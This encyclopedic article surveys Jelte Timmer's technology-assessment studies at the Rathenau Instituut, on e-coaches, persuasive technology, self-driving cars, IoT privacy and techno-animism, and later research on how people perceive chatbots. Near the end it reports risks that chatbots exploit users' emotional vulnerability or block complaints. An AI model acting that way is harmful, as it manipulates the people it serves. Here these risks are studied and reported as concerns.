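# Jelte Timmer: career and work at the Rathenau Instituut

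## Education, early work and career

Jelte Timmer is a Dutch researcher who studied the social and ethical effects of digital technology at the Rathenau Instituut, a public institute in The Hague that advises the Dutch parliament and informs public debate about science and technology. In studies published between 2012 and 2017, Timmer and several colleagues examined self-driving cars, health-coaching apps, and software that influences what its users do. Timmer also wrote a 2016 essay alone about voice-operated devices. The broadest of the joint works, *Urgent upgrade* (Kool, Timmer and colleagues, 2017), originated in a motion in the Dutch Senate and examines how a country can protect its public values while data, software and connected devices spread into everyday life. Public values are the things a society wants to secure for everyone, such as privacy, autonomy and a fair balance of power.

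These subjects have since become part of the debate about how to govern AI. A phone app that advises people to sleep more raises several of the same questions as today's chatbots, including whether the advice is sound, how the provider makes money and where the user's data goes. The Rathenau researchers put those questions to Dutch politicians in November 2014, eight years before the release of ChatGPT.

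### Technology assessment and the Rathenau Instituut

Technology assessment is research and public discussion about the likely social effects of a technology, meant to inform political decisions. An assessor studying self-driving cars asks who will benefit from them, who may be harmed, and what a minister could do about it before the cars become common, whereas a product tester checks whether they brake in time. At the Rathenau Instituut's autumn conference in 2017, Sheila Jasanoff, a professor of science and technology studies at Harvard, reduced technology assessment to four questions, which appear in the institute's *Annual Report 2017*. Is there another way to look at the need that the technology addresses? Who is most likely to get hurt? Who wins and who loses if society adopts it? How can people come to understand it better?

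Around 1980, the physicist Gerhart Rathenau led a government commission on the social consequences of microelectronics. On his advice, the minister of education and sciences set up the institute in 1986 as the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment, with the standing task of studying how science and technology affect society. It took Rathenau's name in 1994, five years after his death, and moved under the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW), which manages research institutes.

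The academy is administratively responsible for the institute, which remains independent in matters of content. In *The dutch Rathenau Instituut*, a profile on the website of the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network, the institute says its constitution gives it a "specific mission" towards the Dutch parliament and society as a whole. It draws up a work programme every two years after consulting the public and interested organisations. For the 2015–2016 programme, staff opened an online suggestion box and held focus groups in Amsterdam and Amersfoort.

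The institute gets most of its money from the government it advises. In 2017 the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science provided €4.2 million of its €4.8 million income, or 88%, and contract research brought in another 11%. The institute had earlier set 25% as both the target and the ceiling for income from outside clients, so as not to depend on them. Depending on a ministry is also a risk, which the institute's place under the academy (KNAW) is meant to reduce. In 2013 education minister Jet Bussemaker told parliament that a committee that evaluated the institute saw no better position for it than as an independent institute under KNAW management. She also welcomed the academy's respect for the institute's independence on matters of substance.

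The institute could criticize government policy without asking permission, but the government did not have to follow its advice. In 2014, for example, Rathenau researchers warned that commercial pressure was eroding the expertise of public safety bodies such as the Netherlands Forensic Institute. When the Socialist Party raised the matter in parliament, the security and justice minister, Ivo Opstelten, replied that private finance was essential for maintaining that expertise.

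The work that led to *Urgent upgrade* included a meeting of experts that the Dutch Senate and the institute organised on 6 May 2014, after Edward Snowden disclosed the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency. The experts discussed what the work of intelligence agencies means for privacy. Before the meeting, institute staff interviewed specialists and wrote a memorandum. One problem they described was that the Dutch intelligence act of 2002 allowed untargeted monitoring only of traffic that did not run through cables, such as satellite traffic, although most communication had since moved to cable. Another was that metadata (who contacts whom, when and from where) had become nearly as revealing as the messages themselves.

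The Senate debated the subject in September and passed several motions in October. In one, senators called on the government to commission the Rathenau Instituut to investigate whether the country needed a committee to advise on the ethics of digitization (the spread of data, software and connected devices into everyday life). This led to the report by Kool and colleagues more than two years later.

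It is less clear how far the institute should take sides. In 2017 Gerdi Verbeet, who chaired its board, compared it in the annual report to an interpreter that gives society the right words to discuss technology and does not take a position. In the same report, the institute promises to describe the options and leave the decisions to politicians. Its researchers still make recommendations, often quite specific ones. They have asked for quality labels on health apps and a state commission on what technology that comes close to the body and private life means for civil rights. Timmer's joint reports both survey a field for decision-makers and argue for particular measures.

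The institute counted 370 references to itself in the Dutch parliament in 2017, and 56 in parliamentary questions and papers in 2014. The two counts may not cover the same documents. Influence is harder to establish than activity, because members of parliament can cite a report without changing their position as a result.

### Psychology, new media and SETUP

Timmer's author biography in the essay collection *The Art of Ethics in the Information Society* (2016) lists a bachelor's degree in psychology and master's degrees in creative development and new media studies. It also mentions that Timmer worked at Mediamatic in Amsterdam and helped found SETUP, a media lab in Utrecht.

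Mediamatic says it works where art, design and science meet. It grew out of curiosity about new possibilities for the arts, and it invites the public to join artists and researchers in workshops, events and laboratories.

SETUP began in 2010 as a temporary experiment. In April of that year, the Utrecht media scholar Mirko Tobias Schäfer (2010) reported in *SetUp Utrecht* that an abandoned ABN Amro bank building on the Neude, a central square, would serve for three months as a playground, work space and meeting place for people in new media. The organisers hoped to turn it into a permanent lab. On "Manic Monday" anyone could walk in and join a team of designers working on the spot. The programme also included workshops on telling stories with location data and on the website software Drupal, and an evening on augmented reality.

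According to *SETUP*, an entry in Monoskop, an online encyclopedia of media art, the founders started SETUP in Utrecht because the city had many university programmes in new media and a fairly large creative industry, but no equivalent of the bigger media labs in Amsterdam and Rotterdam. The entry's most relevant point for Timmer's later career is that SETUP's organisers cared less about the technology itself than about its social implications, cultural meaning and creative uses. They wanted to reach marketeers and Facebook enthusiasts as well as artists and media professionals.

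Timmer was one of several founders, and probably not the most visible. Schäfer credited the start to "the persistent efforts of Tijmen Schep and his indefatigable peers" without listing all the peers. Mediamatic's *Tijmen Schep* describes Schep as co-founder and creative lead, and PublicSpaces' *Jelle van der Ster*, a speaker's biography for a conference on the public internet, describes van der Ster as founder and general director. These accounts do not show what Timmer's share was.

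Later descriptions of SETUP show its resemblance to the Rathenau research. In InfoconDB's *SETUP, de Transmissie & Rodrigo Ferreira*, an entry in a database of hacker conferences, the lab's members ask what negative consequences digitalization can have and how to steer developments in a better direction. They also speak of encouraging an "ethical countermovement". *SETUP asks*, a text by the Creative Industries Fund NL, one of the lab's funders, describes installations, artworks and new vocabulary that make the ethical and social implications of technology tangible.

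This description may not fit SETUP as it was in 2010. Schäfer described the first programme as largely making things and meeting people, and the sharper critical language comes from descriptions of the organisation after it had been running for years. The two organisations also use different methods. SETUP's makers look for what they call an uncomfortable smile, a joke that turns out to touch on something sensitive, and in 2025 they opened a Facebook Museum to help visitors imagine a world after social media. The Rathenau researchers interview experts, review the literature and write for members of parliament. Both groups believe that people without technical training should have a say in how technology develops, and both usually start from a device that people already know.

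According to EPTA, Rathenau staff publicize their findings at festivals as well as through conferences, debates and the national media. The institute launched the 2014 report on health coaching apps, which Timmer wrote with two colleagues, at Border Sessions, a technology festival in The Hague.

### At the Rathenau Instituut

Timmer's name appears on the Rathenau Instituut's studies from 2012 onwards. The institute's *2014 Annual Report* lists "Researcher Jelte Timmer" as a guest on two television programmes, *Editie NL* and *Altijd Wat*, after the launch of the report on e-coaches. An e-coach is an app or device that collects data about a person and advises them on how to live, for example on exercise or sleep. Frans Brom, then head of the technology assessment department, discussed the same findings on the radio. The institute had a duty to inform the public, and such appearances were part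 of a researcher's job.

In 2014, Timmer and Linda Kool edited a volume on self-driving cars and wrote a short accompanying policy brief. With Rinie van Est, they produced the e-coach report and a second brief, on the quality of digital coaches. Timmer also co-wrote a study with five others for the Council of Europe's Committee on Bioethics. It covered the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, and how the results were moving from medical practice into daily life.

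Early in 2014 Timmer's colleagues van Est and Virgil Rerimassie, with two co-authors, described an "intimate technology revolution", in which devices are increasingly found on the body, between people and around them. They expected it to give people more control over their lives, but warned that companies, governments and fellow citizens could use the same devices to influence or even coerce them. Timmer did not co-write that report, but the e-coach study addressed a similar concern in a narrower and more practical form.

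Joint authorship was normal at the Rathenau Instituut. The institute was small, with 52 employees at the end of 2017, and most research was done by mixed teams from fields such as social science, physics, biology, philosophy and law. In 2016 the management replaced the two research departments with six project-based teams, partly so that shared projects would keep knowledge within the institute when employees left, according to its report on that year. The title pages of Timmer's publications therefore show who took part but rarely who had which idea.

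The annual report for 2017 lists two reports with Timmer's name. *Urgent upgrade* came out on 6 February 2017, with Timmer second of four authors. *Regels voor het digitale mensenpark* ("Rules for the digital human park") followed on 23 February, with Timmer second of six. It deals with changing people through their genes and through technology designed to alter what they do or think. No public source gives the dates when Timmer earned degrees, worked at Mediamatic, or joined and left the institute, and none names a later job.

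### The main co-authors

Linda Kool studied social science informatics in Amsterdam and science and technology studies in Maastricht and Oslo, and worked at the applied research organisation TNO before joining the Rathenau Instituut as a senior researcher in 2012, according to TNO's *Linda Kool*. Kool later coordinated the institute's research on digital society and worked with Timmer on self-driving cars, e-coaches and the protection of public values.

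Rinie van Est trained as a physicist and political scientist and was research coordinator at the institute in 2017. His joint work with Timmer includes the e-coach report, the study for the Council of Europe and both reports of February 2017.

Lambèr Royakkers studied mathematics, philosophy and law and teaches the ethics of technology at Eindhoven University of Technology. He wrote *Urgent upgrade* with Kool, Timmer and van Est, and is listed third among the four.

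## Studies of persuasion, data and connected devices

Most of the products that Timmer and colleagues studied before *Urgent upgrade* collect data about their users. The researchers asked when an app may try to change its user's habits, which kind of self-driving car the Dutch government should support, and whether consumers can still control what companies know about them. The devices in these studies date from 2013 to 2016, so the findings about what the technology could do are now out of date.

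### The e-coach

Kool, Timmer and van Est (2013) began with a preliminary study, *Keuzes voor de e-coach* ("Choices for the e-coach"). Their main report came out in Dutch in November 2014 as *Eerlijk advies* ("Honest advice") and in English in January 2015 as *Sincere support* (Kool, Timmer and van Est, eds., 2015). The three researchers wanted to know what new forms of coaching were emerging, what social and political problems these caused, and what conditions society should set for them. In an earlier book from the institute, *Voorgeprogrammeerd* (2012), van 't Hof and colleagues dealt with how the internet guides people's lives.

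*Sincere support* contains five case studies by specialists, on coaches for health, personal finance, energy use, social behaviour and stress at work. The specialists reviewed the literature and interviewed experts and users. Timmer co-wrote the introduction, conclusions and the chapter on social behaviour. That chapter, written with Joris Janssen and Mark Neerincx of TNO, covers apps meant to help children with ADHD or to keep domestic conflicts from escalating.

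Human coaches are expensive and see a client only during sessions. Once a developer has written a coaching app, another copy costs almost nothing, and the app can follow its user all day. In March 2013, an estimated 97,000 apps for healthy living were on the market.

An e-coach works in a loop. It first collects data from questionnaires, from sensors in a phone or wristband, or from other records such as bank statements. Software then looks for patterns in the data, for example that someone eats badly after a stressful day, and compares the results with the user's goal. It then gives advice, such as suggesting a short walk. If the user goes for the walk, the sensors register it and the software uses that information in its next advice. Because it gives advice, an e-coach counts as persuasive technology, technology designed to change what people do or think.

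In the concluding chapter, Kool, Timmer, van Est and Frans Brom use a step counter to show how a wrong number early in the loop leads to wrong advice later. The sensor registers only movement, which the software converts into steps and then into calories. Users compare the result with a general norm, such as 10,000 steps a day, to judge whether they live healthily. A wristband may count lively gestures as steps, yet miss a walk round the supermarket because the wearer's wrist is resting on the trolley. Trackers of the time also undercounted the steps of slow walkers, including obese people and women in the last weeks of pregnancy, so some of the people with most reason to want advice on exercise got advice based on the least accurate data.

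Better sensors would not have settled what to advise, because researchers disagree about what a healthy diet is, as Sander Voerman pointed out in his chapter on health. Bad advice can also do serious harm. When researchers tested four apps for recognising skin cancer in 2013, some classified malignant melanomas as harmless.

Accurate measurements can still expose private information. In 2011 people discovered that Google searches revealed some Fitbit users' sexual activity. The company's wristbands recorded movement day and night and uploaded the data to online profiles. Many users did not know that these profiles were public by default.

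Professional associations' codes require human coaches to keep what clients tell them confidential. An app's provider must follow only general data protection law and its own terms, and may make its money from the data. Mint, a free budgeting service, distinguished between "users", who received the advice, and "clients", the companies that paid for access to those users. A provider with such clients has a reason to recommend whatever earns it the most money.

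A user's autonomy is most at risk when someone else introduces the e-coach. Daimler's FleetBoard system tracked lorries by GPS and gave drivers feedback on how to save fuel. One employer made it compulsory. Fleet managers could also use the data to check on drivers' breaks.

Kool and colleagues did not want to ban e-coaches, which they thought could be very useful. They took their standards from the codes of human coaches, which require expertise, respect for privacy and autonomy, integrity and responsibility, and derived seven recommendations from them:

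- Developers and consumer organisations should create a quality label that tells people what an app can do, for whom, and on what evidence.
- Developers should build privacy protection into the design.
- The government should inform the public about the stricter EU privacy law then in preparation, and enforce it.
- Providers should be open about their persuasive methods.
- The government should use e-coaches itself only under strict conditions, and only with evidence that justifies doing so.
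- Regulators should investigate how e-coaches make money.
- The law should oblige providers to disclose how they make money.

The condition for government use is the strictest. To make speed limiters compulsory in cars, for instance, a ministry would have to show that driving is safer with them than when drivers control their own speed. The burden of proof would grow with the strength of the persuasion and the political controversy over its goal.

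The authors mention in a footnote that people who know how an app is trying to influence them become less susceptible to it. A provider that is open about its methods may therefore end up selling a less effective coach.

### Persuasion at work and at home

Timmer, Kool and van Est looked more closely at employers and insurers in a short conference paper, *Ethical Challenges in Emerging Applications of Persuasive Technology* (2015). They argued from examples and presented no new measurements. Earlier writers on the ethics of persuasion had held that designers should tell users about the persuasion and get their consent. Timmer and colleagues accepted this for people who download an app on their own, but doubted that it was enough when an employer hands out the device.

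They proposed judging each case by whether the user agrees with the goal and whether the user can refuse. Someone who wants more exercise and freely chooses a tracker meets both conditions. A driver who learns that the company also wants data on his breaks can still withdraw if participation is voluntary. Compulsion restricts autonomy even when both sides want the same thing, so the benefits have to be large enough to justify it. If the driver rejects the goal and cannot withdraw, persuasion starts to become coercion.

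It is often hard to tell whether participation is voluntary. The oil company BP gave its staff Fitbit trackers and invited them to a "Million Step Challenge", in which they earned points towards lower health insurance costs. Joining was optional, but employees depend on their employer, colleagues may expect them to take part, and, as the critic Evgeny Morozov had argued, people with little money may be unable to turn down the discount. Car insurers made similar offers. The Dutch company Fairzekering could refund 35% of the premium to drivers with the best score on its monitoring device, and paid nothing to those with the worst.

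Timmer and colleagues also worried about persuasion that people do not notice. A system for better sleep might combine a wristband with a television that suggests going to bed and lamps that change to a soothing colour. It would work in the background, with few natural moments to ask for consent. Research on home heating had already shown that coloured light could influence people while demanding little of their attention. Timmer and colleagues recommended that providers and users discuss goals and methods openly, that employers and governments avoid compulsory persuasion or approach it with great caution, and that designers build systems that can explain their own behaviour.

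Two other joint works place persuasion in a wider context. The Council of Europe study *From Bio to NBIC* (2014) deals with the convergence of information technology with the behavioural and cognitive sciences, and the introduction to *Sincere support* presents the e-coach as an example of this. Van Est, Timmer and four colleagues wrote a first version of the 2017 report *Rules for the digital human park* for a summit of national ethics committees in Berlin in March 2016. The report treats persuasive technology as a way of "taming" people and editing inheritable genes as a way of "breeding" them.

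### How much influence do e-coaches have?

A critic of these warnings could say that e-coaches have too little effect to justify so much worry, and that their effect is mostly good. *Sincere support* contains evidence for both points. Studies had found that people who used activity trackers exercised more. Some jogged on the spot before bed to reach their daily target. But a 2012 study by the consultancy PwC found that half the owners of fitness wristbands stopped wearing them after a while and that people gave up on two-thirds of health apps after one or two tries, and apps cannot manipulate people who don't use them. A later article, *Two Ethical Concerns About the Use of Persuasive Technology for Vulnerable People*, calls help with changing behaviour particularly valuable for vulnerable people despite its concerns, so rules that put developers off could hurt those with the most to gain.

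Several of the harms, however, do not depend on how well the persuasion works. A fleet manager can inspect drivers' breaks even if the drivers save no fuel. A skin cancer app does harm when it is wrong, however unpersuasive it is. Kool and colleagues put the burden of proof on the employer or government that wants to force people to use e-coaches, so weak effects are also a reason not to force them on anyone.

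The objection is stronger against the warnings about homes that steer people without their noticing. Those warnings were based mainly on forecasts and a little experimental work, and Kool and colleagues acknowledged that hardly any research existed on how long the effects of e-coaches last.

### Self-driving cars and public goals

In June 2014 the Dutch infrastructure minister told parliament that the relationship between vehicles and drivers would change more in the next 20 years than in the previous 100 (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu, *Mobiliteitsbeleid*, 2014). The minister wanted the Netherlands to become a leader in self-driving cars. Four months later, in *Tem de robotauto* ("Tame the robot car"), Timmer and Kool (2014) asked what kind of car the self-driving car would be, and whether it would bring the safer, cleaner and less congested traffic the government hoped for. Traffic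 accidents, congestion and pollution cost Dutch society about €20 billion in 2012.

Timmer wrote the conclusions with Kool, van Est, Brom and Bonno Pel of Erasmus University Rotterdam. All five are also named on the English version, *Converging roads* (2015). They interviewed transport experts, reviewed the literature and held a workshop with policymakers and other interested parties.

Their main finding was that people used the phrase "self-driving car" for two different machines. A cooperative car exchanges data with other cars and with roadside equipment. A robot car, such as Google's 2014 prototype, relies on its own cameras, radar, laser and detailed maps. The difference mattered for policy because cooperative cars can brake and accelerate together, so they can drive very close behind one another, which saves fuel and makes room on the road. A robot car needs a longer gap because it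 has to detect the car in front slowing down before it can react. It might make driving safer and more comfortable, but the researchers did not expect it to reduce congestion or environmental harm much.

The Netherlands had spent years on smart roads and preparations for cooperative cars, while American companies were moving ahead with robot cars. With cooperative systems, road authorities and carmakers may each wait for the other, because smart roadside equipment brings little benefit until many cars can use it, and fitting cars for it brings little benefit until the equipment is there. Robot cars avoid this problem because one company can develop most of the technology alone.

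Timmer, Kool and their co-authors recommended that the government distinguish clearly between cooperative cars and robot cars, continue to support cooperative cars, and make robot cars communicate too, for example through compulsory technical standards. One of their reasons, that the country should profit from its earlier investments, is weak on its own because the money was already spent. Their better reason was that people will pay extra for a safe and comfortable car but hardly for shorter traffic jams for everyone else, so carmakers have little incentive to reduce traffic jams unless a government steps in.

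The study also covered the data that cars produce. In 2011 there was an outcry when the public learned that the navigation company TomTom had sold anonymised data on driving speeds and the police had used them to decide where to put speed cameras. The sale was legal and TomTom's terms of use mentioned it, but many customers had not expected it. Insurers, advertisers, road authorities and the police all had an interest in such data, and the authors thought the driver's interest was poorly represented. They asked for clear rules on who owns the data and who may reuse them.

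Citizens and civil society organisations had played almost no part in developing the smart car. According to the study, policymakers had kept their consultations fairly narrow to build trust with industry, and people in the field tended to avoid controversial subjects such as road pricing and privacy. The last of the study's five recommendations was to give the public a say, although the researchers themselves had drawn largely on experts and policymakers.

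### Privacy in the Internet of Things

In 2014 Timmer, Kool and van Est also asked whether the home could remain a place where people can withdraw unobserved once it contains smart meters and other devices that send data out. For *Beyond control* (2016), a study of the Internet of Things (everyday objects fitted with sensors, processors and an internet connection), Eskens, Timmer and colleagues took this question to the companies and experts shaping such devices. They meant the study to inform Dutch policymakers, who would have to deal with products designed in California.

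Sarah Eskens, Timmer, Kool and van Est worked with the innovation network of the Dutch consulate general in San Francisco. They reviewed the literature, interviewed eight people and held a round table with eleven participants in November 2015. They consulted people from business, universities, government and civil society, including Microsoft's chief privacy officer, a Google spokesperson and a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The study can show which ideas were in circulation, but it consulted too few people to measure how common they were.

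Most of the interviewees understood privacy as control over personal data. The idea owes much to the American legal scholar Alan Westin, who in 1967 described privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how much others learn about them. It suits a website, where a visitor can read a notice and click a button, but a light bulb has no screen to show a notice. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, expected a family of four to own around 50 connected devices by 2022, and few people would want to manage the settings of all of them.

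Some interviewees thought that better controls would solve the problem. Google was working on devices that respond to hand movements. Others wanted apps to request each permission when they need it, such as access to the camera or the user's location, instead of requesting them all on installation. Chris Hoofnagle of the University of California, Berkeley, was more sceptical. He said that Facebook offers its users plenty of privacy settings and then waits for them to give up large amounts of personal data anyway.

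Several participants therefore wanted to relieve consumers of some of the work. Microsoft's privacy officer suggested that companies identify the most sensitive uses of data and ask people only about those. Participants at the round table argued that manufacturers should assess complicated risks themselves, and that liability and consumer law should give them a reason to do it well. Eskens and colleagues agreed. Parents do not check the chemicals in a doll before buying it, because the maker must follow safety rules, and the researchers wanted responsibility for connected products to be divided in a similar way.

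The researchers also thought that control over data left out part of what privacy protects. If the buyer of a smart television agrees to data collection, the set may still monitor the rest of the family, including children, who have not agreed. The researchers raised autonomy and human dignity several times at the round table but could not get a substantial discussion going. They had no ready solution and admitted that nobody was close to turning such values into practical guidelines for software. They recommended a wider public debate and welcomed the ethics advisory group that the European Data Protection Supervisor had just set up.

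### Rules on manipulative design in 2026

Some of the recommendations in these studies have since become law. The EU privacy regulation that Kool and colleagues told developers to prepare for has applied since May 2018. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Significant harm is a high threshold, and a wristband that persuades its owner to take an evening walk falls well below it. Most of the e-coaches in *Sincere support* probably do too.

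In the Netherlands, much of the supervision falls to the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM). Kool and colleagues had wanted ACM and one other regulator to investigate how e-coaches make money. In *Focus op Digitale Economie 2026* (2026), its plan for the year, ACM notes that many digital businesses make money by influencing users' behaviour and holding their attention. It accepts that companies may tempt consumers, but not mislead them. Its examples of misleading design include subscriptions that are hard to cancel, false claims that a product has almost sold out, and a customer service chatbot that makes it impossible to file a complaint. ACM warns that AI can make such deception easier for companies and harder for people to recognise. It planned to act in 2026 against companies that use deceptive design, with other European regulators where necessary. It also planned to press video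 game makers to limit the harm from techniques that lead to excessive spending and playing time, to which minors are especially sensitive.

The authority also expects people to gain more say over the data from their connected devices. Its main reason is economic, as it wants firms other than the manufacturer to use the data for new products. Eskens and colleagues had been more concerned with what those firms might learn about the people at home.

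## The essay on devices that talk back

The study of the Internet of Things covered how people can control household devices that have no screen. In *Techno-Animism*, Timmer (2016) turned to how people will understand such devices once they can speak. The essay appears on pages 132 to 137 of *The Art of Ethics in the Information Society*, edited by Liisa Janssens. It relies more than the joint reports do on psychology and media studies, the fields in which Timmer had trained.

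Timmer referred to *Her*, Spike Jonze's film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. The story seemed less far-fetched once Apple had introduced its digital assistant, Siri, and talking to a phone was becoming normal. Timmer suggested that techno-animism could become an important way for people to make sense of their devices, by thinking of them as if they were living beings with a personality and a will.

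### From typed commands to conversation

The essay begins with the history of the interface. People first operated computers by typing commands they had to memorize. Icons made this easier because a picture of a folder or a waste bin shows what the user can do with it. A conversational interface needs neither commands nor icons, because it lets people speak or write to a computer in ordinary language. They then converse with the computer instead of operating it.

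Computers are also disappearing into lamps, thermostats and cars, so users lose the visual clues that showed them what a computer was doing and what else it could do. They still want to know why the lamp changed colour, so they treat it as if it had a mind, the nearest model they have for something that listens, answers and acts on its own.

Timmer's example is a smart home that misreads its resident. The system takes the resident's fast driving as a sign of stress, though someone may drive fast because they are late or the road is empty. If the house then dims the lights, the resident sees the change but not the car's data or the rule that links speed to stress. The resident could easily conclude, wrongly, that the house is in a mood, and would not know that disconnecting the car could solve the problem.

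Timmer saw advantages in techno-animism too. Social interaction is intuitive, since people learn to talk long before they learn to use software. Techno-animism may also encourage respect for our surroundings, if people take better care of things they experience as partners. But a device's personality hides the purposes of the company that made it, because a user talking to a helpful voice easily forgets that a business decided what it would recommend. The system also gathers more and more information about users while their understanding of it declines. This affects the balance of power, one of the public values in the institute's later work.

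If Timmer is right, designers have to make a device pleasant to talk to and also give people a way to find out why it acted and whose interests it serves. Timmer, Kool and van Est had recommended in 2015 that persuasive systems be able to explain their own behaviour. Speech could help, because residents can ask a talking house why it dimmed the lights, which they cannot do with an icon. But the answer is useful only if it gives the real cause, and the maker has considerable influence over what the house says.

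### ELIZA and the polite students

The essay's oldest evidence is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966. ELIZA searched typed sentences for keywords and turned the sentences into replies, often questions, like those of a psychotherapist. It did not understand what people wrote. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

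Timmer also cites the experiments of Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who argued that people treat computers as social actors. According to Heppner (2024), almost all research on conversational agents and social robots refers to this theory. In the best-known experiment, which Nass and two colleagues published in 1994, a computer taught Stanford students facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the computer's performance on the same machine gave it an average score of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who used an identical machine in the next room, as if the first group did not want to criticise it directly. Each group had only ten students.

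Reeves and Nass explained this through evolution. For most of human history only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain responds to any social signal as if it came from a living creature. They expected everyone to react this way, whatever their age or experience. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that people did so even while denying that computers deserved social treatment.

Both cases show that it takes very little to make people respond socially to a machine. They are weaker evidence that people come to believe a machine has a mind when its technology is hidden. The secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, and the students used computers every day. A person can be polite to a machine out of habit and still explain its behaviour correctly. Reeves and Nass distinguished these automatic reactions from anthropomorphism, the conscious belief that a thing has human characteristics.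 Techno-animism is closer to anthropomorphism, because it is a way of explaining what devices do.

### Politeness thirty years later

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts, but did not reproduce its result. Both groups gave the computer an average score of 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology as a social actor only while it is new. Students in the early 1990s knew computers mainly as machines for word processing and email, so one that commented on their answers was a novelty.

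The negative result has other possible explanations. Heyselaar could not obtain the original model of computer, and people today may assume that all computers share data through the cloud, in which case they might have been equally polite on both machines. A single experiment on a plain desktop computer is also weak evidence about a device that speaks. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) accepts the negative result and asks which features, such as a name, an avatar or a personality, make people treat a computer socially again.

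If novelty were the whole explanation, people should lose interest in talking machines as they get used to them. Some evidence suggests they do. In a study that Heyselaar cites, people who talked with a chatbot over three weeks rated it less likeable and less intimate with each conversation. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 study, again found that a chatbot with a more human conversational style gave people a stronger sense of social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that the social response will hold for today's chatbots because they are still new, which leaves open what will happen once the novelty fades.

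### What people see in a chatbot

In a much larger study, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to pass itself off as human. Almost 68% found it somewhat or completely humanlike. Given a list of qualities, 78% rated it as empathetic and 75% as conscious.

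These figures seem to confirm Timmer's prediction, but fewer than 0.5% of participants mentioned consciousness or a soul when asked to say in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Far more mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) or its speed (22.5%). People may agree with a questionnaire statement that a chatbot is conscious without having thought of it during the conversation. The study is therefore good evidence that fluent conversation makes a machine seem human, but much weaker evidence that people explain what it does by imagining a mind inside it.

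Frequent users of AI found the chatbot about as humanlike as other people did, which counts somewhat against the view that the impression fades with experience. People in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria found it more humanlike than people in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States did. Writers on the subject often expect Japanese people to be especially open to the idea of living machines, because Shinto tradition recognises spirits in objects. The lower score in Japan is only tentative evidence against this, as just 100 participants came from there.

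Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then varied the chatbot's design in a second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike version had a name, used informal language, varied its response time and showed warmth. People rated it about 0.4 points higher for human likeness on a five-point scale than the most machine-like version, but they did not consider it more conscious or competent. Its effect on trust varied by country, and it did not raise trust everywhere. Timmer's concern that a friendly personality will make people less critical therefore applies to some users more than others.

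### Trust and respect

Timmer hoped that social interaction might make people more respectful, but feared that it would make them too open with systems they do not understand. Research comparing how people behave towards machines and towards other people supports his fear more than his hope.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) covers 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or a machine that performed equally well. People trusted the machines about as much as they trusted humans and told them as much about themselves, but they were less helpful and generous to the machines and felt less moral obligation. The gap in helpfulness was 0.65 standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as medium-sized. *One size fits all?* (2026) similarly found that people treated robots less considerately than they treated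 humans.

Zhou and colleagues also found that people attributed less agency, the capacity to act on purpose, to machines than to humans. This is compatible with techno-animism, because people may still see much more of a will in these machines than in a toaster. The gap was large when people met a robot face to face, but smaller and no longer statistically significant when they interacted through a computer. None of the studies used generative AI, and most covered a single encounter, so the results may not apply to someone who talks to the same chatbot every day.

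Even if people learned to be kind to their devices, the habit might not extend beyond them. According to *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025), it is unclear whether people's behaviour towards AI assistants affects how they treat one another. Timmer's hope concerned our surroundings more broadly, which is even harder to test.

The fear seems most justified in emotional conversations. Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when people believed they were talking to a human. Labelling the AI honestly therefore removed the advantage, at least in a first conversation between strangers. Users of AI companions, however, know they are talking to an AI and still return. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026),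 a review of research on such relationships, describes two risks beyond misunderstanding how the technology works. A person may come to rely on a chatbot so much that it displaces human support. A chatbot may also exploit someone's emotional vulnerability to influence their choices, keep them using the product or get them to disclose more. The second risk is close to what Timmer meant by hidden purposes.

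Speech may also change whether people feel they caused what a device does. In the two studies reported in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), participants who gave a computer an instruction had no immediate feeling that they had caused the final outcome themselves. If the same happens at home, a person who tells the house to lock the door may feel less responsible for whether it is locked.

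### Animism as a design goal

Some designers now want to produce the effect that Timmer described with mixed feelings. The design theorist Betti Marenko, whom the essay cites, had already treated animism as something designers could use. Marenko and Philip van Allen proposed giving devices small simulated quirks to make users curious. *Talking Spell* (2025) presents a wearable device that lets people talk with everyday objects, such as a stuffed toy they hug while sharing their troubles.

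*A(I)nimism* (2025), a project from a class at MIT, cites Timmer's essay for the idea that people explain invisible technology through familiar social metaphors. Its makers see this as an opportunity. They built a "portal" of cherry wood and plastic, with a camera, a microphone and a light that pulses like breathing. A visitor holds up an object and says "awaken". A language model describes the object from a photograph and invents a personality for it, and the object seems to answer in a synthetic voice. The system stores the photograph and the conversation, so if a visitor brings the object back, it recognises the object by comparing images and uses the earlier conversation in its replies.

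The makers hope that this will foster empathy and care for ordinary things, the benefit Timmer also thought possible. They describe a prototype but report no test of whether visitors felt or behaved differently afterwards. They acknowledge that people could become attached to such objects or even treat them as idols.

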